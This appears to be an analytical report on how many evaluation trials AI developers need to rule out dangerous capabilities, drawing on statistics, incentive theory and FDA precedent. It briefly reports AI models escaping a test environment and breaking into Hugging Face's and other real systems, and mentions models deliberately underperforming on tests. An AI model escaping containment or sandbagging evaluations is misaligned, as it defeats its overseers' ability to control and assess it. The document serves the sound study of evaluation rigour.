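A developer that knows its model is dangerous might still take the test and hope to pass by luck. To deter this, the chance that a bad product passes must be smaller than the cost of the test divided by the value of a pass, as Tetenov (2014) shows in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*.

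Bates and colleagues illustrate the condition with a clinical trial that costs $10 million and that a worthless drug passes 5 percent of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with a worthless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80 percent of the time, 56 percent of approved drugs would be worthless.

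The same condition applies to the 5 percent bound. At the prices above, 59 trials cost 59 and a pass is worth 1,000, so the chance that a dangerous model passes must be below 5.9 percent. A model exactly at the threshold passes 4.8 percent of the time, which is just low enough. If a pass were worth 10,000, the developer would expect to gain 485 from a test that costs 59, so it would run it. The test would have to require 92 clean trials to remove that incentive. As trials get cheaper relative to the value of a pass, the test must require more clean trials.

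Drug trials are expensive, which helps deter companies from testing ineffective drugs. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), a later version of the theory, puts the ratio of cost to benefit at around 15 percent for an average Phase III trial, the large human trial that precedes approval. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends allowing a false-positive rate of only a quarter of this ratio, which keeps ineffective drugs to at most a quarter of those approved.

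Very profitable drugs are harder to regulate. Bates and colleagues simplify the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into a few protocols and ask when testing a placebo would be profitable if the trials cost $50 million in total. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo passes about once in 1,600 attempts, and testing one is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success out of two is enough, testing a placebo makes an average profit of $444 million when approval would bring in $10 billion.

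These calculations assume that the tester cannot stop when the results suit it. Suppose a developer runs 59 trials, extends the test to 93 if it has had one hit, and extends it again to 124 if it has had two. A model with a true rate of 5 percent then passes about 9 percent of the time rather than 5 percent, because the developer gets three chances to pass. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show which payment rules remain safe when testers can stop at any time. The payment must follow a running score that averages no more than 1 for a bad product, whenever the tester stops.

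For the 5 percent threshold, such a score can start at 1, rise by about 4 percent with each clean trial and drop to a fifth of its value with each hit. The developer passes if the score ever reaches 20. A model at or above the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, however long the developer continues. Letting the developer continue makes the test longer. Passing takes 73 trials instead of 59 if all are clean, and each hit adds another 40.

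Developers could also leave out trials that went badly. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a researcher who takes many measurements and reports only the best ones. This can help the person judging the results. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of many measurements is more informative than one chosen at random, provided the judge allows for the selection. With other kinds of error, it is less informative.

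Selecting among hits and clean trials does much more harm when the evaluator doesn't know about it. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time gives about 90 clean trials in 100, and any 59 of them would look like a pass. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment on such selection, found that people playing the researcher manipulated samples much as the theory predicts and always benefited from being able to do so. The people judging their results behaved significantly differently from what the theory predicts.

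### How strict to be

A strict requirement can also keep safe products off the market. In the table for the 5 percent bound, a model with a true rate of 1 percent fails the 59-trial test almost half the time. If a trial cost 20 instead of 1, those 59 trials would cost more than a pass is worth, so even a developer with a safe model would skip the test and accept the safeguards.

In Henry and Ottaviani's analysis of this trade-off, an evaluator who can ask for more research without paying for it keeps demanding evidence after it has enough to prefer approval. This higher standard makes the firm give up sooner when early results are bad, so some good products never reach the market. Both the evaluator and the firm do better if the evaluator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard.

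Who should have the final say depends on how much research and delay cost. When both cost nothing, an evaluator who commits to a standard gets every decision right, while a firm in charge of its own testing brings too many harmful products to market. When they cost enough, society can do better by leaving the firm in charge. The case for moving the burden of proof to AI developers is therefore strongest where trials are cheap and quick, and weaker for evaluations that need months of work by human specialists.

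### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

Drug regulation has already moved the burden of proof in this way. Kaur notes that early drug approvals relied on the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. The practice lasted much longer for the heart risks of diabetes treatments, which researchers rarely evaluated before 2008, according to *Narrative review of data supporting alternate first-line therapies over metformin*. In 2007, a pooled analysis of trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised concern. It estimated that the drug multiplied the risk of death from heart disease by 1.64, with a plausible range of 0.98 to 2.74, so the data were compatible with both no effect and nearly three times the risk.

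The FDA responded in December 2008 with guidance for companies, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* and *Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* describe how it worked:

1. The company pools its mid-stage and late-stage trials and counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The reviewers who classify these events do not know which patients took the drug.
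2. It divides the risk among patients on the drug by the risk among the others, and calculates a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio.
3. If the upper end of the interval is 1.8 or more, the drug does not qualify for approval.
4. If the upper end is between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA can approve the drug, but the company will generally have to run another trial after launch to bring it below 1.3.
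5. If the upper end is already below 1.3, the company can skip that trial.

Under these rules, finding no harm in a small study was not enough for approval. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* points out that an underpowered study blocked approval just as a bad result did.

Under a standard approximation for two equal groups, a drug with no effect on the heart has an even chance of getting its upper bound below 1.8 once 45 patients have had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal heart event, and a 90 percent chance after 122 such events. Getting below 1.3 takes 224 events for an even chance and 611 for a 90 percent chance. The rule therefore rewarded a company with a harmless drug for enrolling more patients, just as the developer with a safe model gains from running more trials in the 5 percent example.

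The extra patients are expensive. If 2 in 100 patients have an event each year, observing 611 events requires about 10,000 patients followed for three years. The FDA asked companies to include high-risk patients, who have events more often. Trials also had to supply at least two years of heart-safety data, according to *GLP-1RAs in type 2 diabetes*. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients* reports that the agency maintained a robust protocol need not lengthen development.

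The guidance was not legally binding, but *Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* credits it with starting numerous trials. By 2016, companies had completed at least seven large trials across three drug classes. The rosiglitazone scare might have prompted some of them without the guidance, and comparing the years before and after 2008 cannot separate the two influences. But the guidance, unlike the scare, specified how much harm the trials had to rule out.

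None of the trials found an increase in ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), according to *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Some found that the drug protected the heart, and the FDA approved Jardiance and Victoza for reducing deaths from heart disease. Later research also refuted the warning about rosiglitazone. The rule imposed large costs to look for a harm that did not appear, but the trials also found benefits that companies might never have paid to look for.

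In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers to reconsider both bounds. It later withdrew the guidance and issued a replacement draft that relaxed the burden of proof, but only after a decade of large trials had failed to find the harm it feared. The agency says the draft reflects the advisers' discussion of the completed trials. The Pink Sheet reports that companies can skip the dedicated heart trials under the draft, but their late-stage trials must follow patients for longer and include a more varied group.

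## Where a developer's incentives differ from a scientist's

The scientist in Braganza's model earns a fixed sum for a positive finding and nothing for any other result. Every observation costs the same, journals set the standard of proof, and there is no penalty for a finding that later turns out to be false. AI developers face different conditions on each point, and some of these differences favor running more trials while others favor running fewer.

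### What a hit costs

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. The company's policy then grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 was a set of basic measures, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Level 3 added classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and more than a hundred security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said then that it had to apply Level 3 to any model that had reached a weapons threshold or that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one.

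According to Anthropic's *System card*, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the capability, but it released a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, under Level 2. For Opus 4, an inconclusive result had the same consequence as a finding that the model had the capability.

That consequence was a fairly small burden for Anthropic, which expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company had also started on the Level 3 protections early because it expected one of its next models to need them. Anthropic (2026) later called the costs of the change "reasonable".

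Preparing safeguards early lowers H, the cost of a hit in the payoff formula, relative to L, the developer's loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. In the earlier example, with b = p = 0.1, c = 1 and L = 500, the developer does best with no trials when H = 1,000. If existing safeguards cut H to 100, it does best with 14 trials.

But a developer that will apply the safeguards whatever the test finds has no financial reason to run any trials before launch, since no result would change the release. Anthropic still had a reason to test Opus 4 further, because it said it might remove or adjust the Level 3 protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

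An inconclusive result on its Astra model disrupted OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided in early August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

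The test result may not have been the only reason for the new measures. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, which does not rule out that the breach contributed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced results that raised their costs, so developers don't always avoid bad news. These cases are weaker evidence of how often developers stop testing too soon, because when a short test misses a capability, there is nothing to announce.

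### When a hit pays

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to the public. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. No threshold forced the decision, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The launch brought Anthropic much attention, and sceptics argued that the company was exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

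Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two abilities. One is developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of a known flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some comparisons that had made the two models look equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

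The evidence is weaker for the other ability, finding flaws. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic for its partners, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model's cyber capabilities are more than hype, though it can't say that every part was a big jump.

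A dangerous capability can be real and still help a developer sell its model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the next Mythos model. It does not answer prompts about security, biology or chemistry and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, costs twice as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship. Customers pay for the model's general ability, so we can't tell from the price what the cyber findings were worth, but it shows that a developer can add heavy restrictions and still charge more. OpenAI also combined a warning with a sales pitch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) describes a call on which company officials told reporters that Astra could spot more security vulnerabilities than any OpenAI model then available to the public.

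A developer that gains from a hit is more like Braganza's scientist, but it has an incentive to run more trials, not fewer. A scientist's chance of a false positive stays at 5 percent whatever the sample size, while a developer that needs only one impressive success is more likely to get it with every trial it adds. It might then overstate the results. This probably matters most in cybersecurity, where defenders will pay for the same skills that attackers want. There is no comparable market for a model that can help make a nerve agent.

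### What an inconclusive test obliges a developer to do

A scientist with an inconclusive result usually has nothing to publish. For an AI developer, the consequences of such a result depend largely on a safety framework that the developer wrote.

The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2024 Anthropic dropped several fixed rules about testing, including one that set aside 1 percent of computing for elicitation, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with Level 2 protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed Level 3 protections and a follow-up assessment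 to confirm that they were enough. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA's rule on heart risk did, so a test too weak to settle the question should not have qualified a model for Level 2 protections.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, has no direct counterpart to that rule. Anthropic must still say whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds, but Version 3.0 asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of defining future protections as levels with fixed lists of controls. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on whether an evaluation can "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Where safeguards already keep the risk low, it may say less about whether the model has crossed the threshold, because the answer is "less load-bearing". For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic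 found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passed the threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change, including a political climate opposed to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements without other developers. The reason most relevant to testing is what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Larger samples won't help settle the question if success on a test has little to do with success in making a weapon.

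In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version broke promises many people had relied on, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic replies that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

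Whoever is right, the change has two opposite effects on testing. If a hit is less likely to force a pause, a developer has less reason to avoid finding a hit. But it also gains less from a convincing clean result, so it has less reason to pay for a long test.

Counting trials is no longer the natural way to test for some thresholds. Anthropic's July 2026 version of the threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably involve automation. Repeating a coding task does not show whether either condition holds. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more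 capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than rely on that judgment alone.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. If results are unclear, the company's Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper testing. If a model might be deliberately underperforming on tests, OpenAI can assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, so that the uncertainty counts against release.

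With Astra, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason for tighter controls, though it paused only some of the work. It then began rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before it launches a model that has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels. The review must show in detail how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). That announcement gives no rule for cases where a test doesn't settle whether a model has reached the level. DeepMind does say it applies some protections before a model reaches the level, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. With smaller steps like these, a single positive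 result could have milder consequences for the developer.

Developers can also revise these commitments, including their own tests for release, while a scientist who wants to publish cannot lower a journal's standard of significance. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Of the changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes, and they left out weakenings more often than strengthenings. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

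### What a mistake costs

Release exposes a model to far more attempts than any evaluation does. A model that shows a dangerous capability in 1 of every 1,000 attempts has a 97 percent chance of never showing it in 29 trials. If people then make 100,000 similar attempts after release, about 100 will succeed. Scientists rarely retest a finding on anything like this scale, and a failed replication often does the original scientist little harm.

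A mistake in the test hurts the developer only if someone notices that attackers have succeeded and traces their success to the model, and attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Classifiers block some attempts before the model can answer, and a restricted release reduces the number of people who try. These measures protect the public, but they also make it less likely that anyone will discover the mistake.

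The law changes developers' incentives less than one might expect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the response to the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the breach did not trigger the requirement. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

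OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. Anthropic then disclosed evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Reputation evidently influences disclosure even without a legal duty, though nobody outside the companies can say how much, or how many incidents stay private.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

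Whether this leads to more trials depends on what counts as an adequate evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, sets expectations for the quality of testing. METR's (2025) template for such a framework includes sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations. An inspector could use these general demands to challenge a very short test, but they do not by themselves set a number of trials, a level of statistical power or an upper bound. A developer could therefore argue that ten trials were rigorous enough.

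Zhu explains that companies that sign the EU code must send each framework update to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, while California gives large developers thirty days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks. Neither rule makes a developer list every commitment it has altered, so a weaker testing requirement could go unnoticed.

Lawsuits may raise L further. Goyal and colleagues mention a wave of litigation over harms connected with chatbots. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurers can, developers will bear more of their losses themselves and should test more. But no company can pay more than it owns, so even strict liability would cover only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

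### Money and time

Automated trials are cheap compared with what is at stake. Epoch AI lists a budget of 100 million tokens, or word fragments, for each run on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one run would cost $500 and 59 runs about $30,000. Anthropic offered its partners $100 million in credits, so computing costs seem unlikely to explain why a large developer would stop at ten runs of such a test. Studies with human participants or laboratory work are harder to extend, because each additional trial needs people, supervision and often months.

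Deadlines have affected evaluations. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Outside testers also run short of time. Those who tested Mythos Preview had so little time that their results are only a lower bound on the model's ability, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's evaluations.

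OpenAI has responded to faster releases by favouring evaluations that it can run quickly on many models, with deeper checks from time to time. This could mean more trials, because automated runs can take place in parallel, and with enough computing capacity 59 runs take hardly longer than ten. A tight deadline is therefore a better explanation for weak elicitation or a small human study than for a small number of trials in an automated test.

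### The people who run the tests

A scientist who runs an experiment usually gets the credit for it. In an AI company, the people who run an evaluation often aren't the ones who gain most from a release. An evaluator may build a reputation by finding dangers that others missed, and that reputation could help them get a job at a university or a government institute. But an evaluator who owns shares in the company also gains when a model sells. It isn't known which motive is stronger, or how much say evaluators have over the number of trials.

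At Anthropic, subject specialists write the risk assessment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Such rules make it riskier for a company to cut a test short against its own policy, but they help less when the policy doesn't specify how long the test should be.

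Outside evaluators have mixed motives too. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. They recommend standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. An evaluator that needs another contract may prefer to find no dangerous capability. An organisation funded by grants or public money may get more attention from one trial that shows a dangerous capability than from a hundred that do not, which would give it a reason to keep testing.

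Anthropic rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on work for it and similar companies. However, it requires an outside review only in certain cases, such as when a risk report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. The reviewers judge the report's evidence and reasoning, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which leaves little time to run many new trials.

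Outsiders with limited access can sometimes compensate by running more queries. In one of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, which estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internal workings. But access was decisive for detecting manipulated answers.

### The assumptions side by side

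Several of the effects in the table depend on H and L, which outsiders cannot observe, so it is unknown whether incentives push developers as a group towards shorter or longer tests overall. The pressure towards short tests is clear in some cases, such as when a model is near the threshold, a hit would cost the developer a lot, and a missed danger would cost it little.

| Assumption | Scientist | AI developer | Effect on trial numbers |
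|---|---|---|---|
| Result that pays | A positive finding | Usually a clean result, sometimes a hit | Fewer if a clean result pays, more if a hit pays; net direction unknown |
| Cost of the unwanted result | No publication | From moderate computing costs to paused development | Fewer as the cost rises |
| Result decides the outcome | Yes | Not if safeguards apply in any case | Fewer, even without a preference for a clean result |
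| Inconclusive result | Earns nothing | Depends on the developer's framework | More if it triggers safeguards and the model is well below the threshold; otherwise unknown |
| Standard of proof | Journals set it | The developer largely sets it and can revise it | Probably fewer |
| Cost of being wrong | Often small | Lawsuits, fines and lost trust, if someone traces the harm | More, by an unknown amount |
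| Price of an observation | Constant in the model | Low for automated trials, high for human studies | More for automated trials, fewer for human studies |
| Time pressure | Races to publish | Release schedules and short access for outsiders | Fewer, mainly in human studies |
| Who collects the data | The person who gains from the result | Staff and outside evaluators with mixed motives | Unknown |

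## How many trials a safety claim needs

The number of trials needed to support a rule-out claim should depend on how low a success rate the developer wants to claim and how sure it needs to be, regardless of what it stands to gain. A developer can set both values before testing and then calculate the number of trials in five steps.

### Step 1: Choose the threshold rate

The threshold rate applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 5 percent, an attacker with ten attempts has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

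Working backwards from the harm is safer. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 10 percent chance that an attacker ever succeeds. The threshold rate must then be about 1 percent for an attacker with ten attempts and about 0.1 percent for one with a hundred. By the formula in step 2, the test needs about 28 clean trials for each attempt the attacker can make, which is 285 trials in the first case and 2,844 in the second.

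The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the crime. Someone attacking computer networks can run a model thousands of times and will know immediately when it gets in. Each attempt to make a nerve agent from a model's instructions may take weeks and use scarce chemicals, and a mistake could kill the attacker.

Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, although the formula assumes they are. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the success rate vary between harmful requests, and the risk then grows more slowly as an attacker repeats a request. In an extreme case, a model might succeed every time on one task in twenty and never on the others. Its average success rate is 5 percent, and so is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a randomly chosen task. But an attacker who knows which task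 works will succeed every time, so a low average does not show that a model is safe if attackers can choose their task.

### Step 2: Calculate the number of clean trials

A model at the threshold rate p gives a clean result in n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep that probability at or below 5 percent, the test needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

This gives 29 trials for a threshold of 10 percent, 59 for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. The same equation, solved for p, gives the upper bound after n clean trials:

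Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Zero successes in five trials is compatible with a success rate as high as 45 percent. The upper limit is 26 percent for ten trials and 9.5 percent for thirty. A developer that reports no successes in ten trials has therefore not ruled out that the model succeeds one time in four.

The bound means that a model with a higher true rate would give a clean result less than 5 percent of the time, not that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of lying below the bound.

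Doctors have used a shortcut for this calculation since 1983, when Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has had a complication, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. The shortcut works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients. With five trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 60 percent, while the exact calculation gives 45 percent.

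If there are hits, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the exact upper bound on the model's success rate. The bound is the rate at which a model would have a 5 percent chance of producing that many hits or fewer.

| Trials | Rule of three, no hits | Exact bound, no hits | Exact bound, one hit | Exact bound, two hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 39% | 51% |
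| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The next table turns this around and gives the number of trials needed to get the upper bound below a threshold.

| Threshold rate | No hits | One hit | Two hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A developer that expects an occasional hit from a model below the threshold should plan one of the longer tests from the start, because extending a short test after a hit raises the error rate above 5 percent.

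These numbers apply to one claim. Suppose a developer tests twenty separate capabilities with 59 trials each, and the model's success rate is exactly at the 5 percent threshold on all of them. The chance that at least one test records no successes is then about 63 percent. To hold the chance of any such misleading result to 5 percent, the developer needs 117 trials without a success for each capability.

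### Step 3: Decide whether to bound one model or compare two

A rule-out claim based on a comparison with an older model needs far more trials than a bound on the new model alone. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the rate of harmful output from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, with 80 percent power, takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided one. Bounding a single model's rate below 1 percent takes 299 prompts if none of them produces harmful output.

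The usual approximation for two rates, p₁ and p₂, shows where the larger number comes from:

n per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent. Both models contribute random error. The required number of trials grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the trials. Even a large difference in a common behaviour takes hundreds of trials to detect. *Physical AI*, a robotics survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives a figure of 356 trials per system to distinguish a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one.

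Running few trials favours a developer that wants to find no difference between two models. With 300 trials per model, a one-sided test would miss a rise in the true rate from 1 percent to 3 percent almost half the time. The remedy is to name a margin in advance and show that the new model's rate is not higher by more than that margin, an approach that Campbell and Gustafson proposed for scientific journals. If both models have a true rate of 1 percent and the margin is one percentage point, this takes about 1,220 trials per model for 80 percent power.

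Comparisons of overall benchmark scores have the same weakness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score from one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Detecting a two-point difference with 80 percent power took nine runs of the benchmark for each agent.

In a human-uplift study, the sample size is the number of people, not the number of model runs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has an effect. This reduces false discoveries, but in a safety test it makes real uplift easier to miss. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at a task without the model and 30 percent succeed with it. A study with 50 people in each group has about a 73 percent chance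 of detecting this difference at the 0.05 level, but only about a 41 percent chance at 0.005. Keeping the 73 percent chance at 0.005 takes about 70 percent more people. A developer that wants to rule out uplift should instead report the upper bound on the difference between the groups.

### Step 4: Correct for correlated trials

The formulas so far assume that each trial brings fresh information. Most evaluations run a model several times on each of a few tasks, and runs of the same task tend to come out alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if runs of one task resemble each other no more than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task gives the same result. With m runs per task, the effective sample size is

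Effective sample size = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 44 office tasks in simulated email, calendar and document services. Each task was run five times per condition, after a pilot with 30 repeats. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports that the correlation between repeats of the same task in that pilot was 0.48. At that value, 100 trials made up of twenty tasks run five times each give about as much information as 34 independent trials.

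The correction depends heavily on ρ, which varies between tests. The figure of 0.48 comes from continuous scores. For the yes-or-no outcome of whether an agent damaged a database, Khurdi found a ρ of 0.21 across all model-task combinations in one set and 0.31 among those where damage occurred at least once. At these values, the same 100 runs would be worth 54 and 45 trials. A developer can't estimate ρ from a completely clean result, because every run of every task came out the same, so it has to estimate ρ from a model that sometimes succeeds or assume a cautious value.

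Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a count of independent trials. A beta-binomial model accounts for the correlation between runs on the same task by letting the success rate differ from task to task. For 100 runs with no successes on twenty tasks, with ρ = 0.48, it gives an upper bound of about 6.2 percent. Treating the runs as independent gives 3.0 percent, and using the effective sample size of 34 gives 8.4 percent. The effective sample size is a reasonable way to flag the problem, but a published bound should come from the beta-binomial model.

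#### Why repeats cannot replace tasks

Running the twenty tasks 30 times each instead of five would raise the effective sample size only from 34 to 40. More repeats could never raise it above 20/0.48, or about 42. A hundred different tasks run once each would count as 100 trials, if the tasks are not variations on a few ideas.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so repeats added information about only 35 tasks. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another. That stability shows that the result would repeat on the same 128 tasks, but not how the agent would do on different ones.

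Small changes in wording can matter as much as a change of task. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. A developer could have run the original wording ten thousand times without seeing a harmful answer.

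If new tasks cost nothing, the best plan is to run each one once. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) generates variants of a coding task with software and shows that, for a fixed number of runs, running each variant once gives the most precise estimate. Dangerous-capability tasks are more expensive because experts have to write and check them. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of runs per task as √[(C/c)(1 − ρ)/ρ], where C is the cost of adding a task, c is the cost of a run, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If a new task costs as much as 25 runs and ρ is 0.48, the best number is about five.

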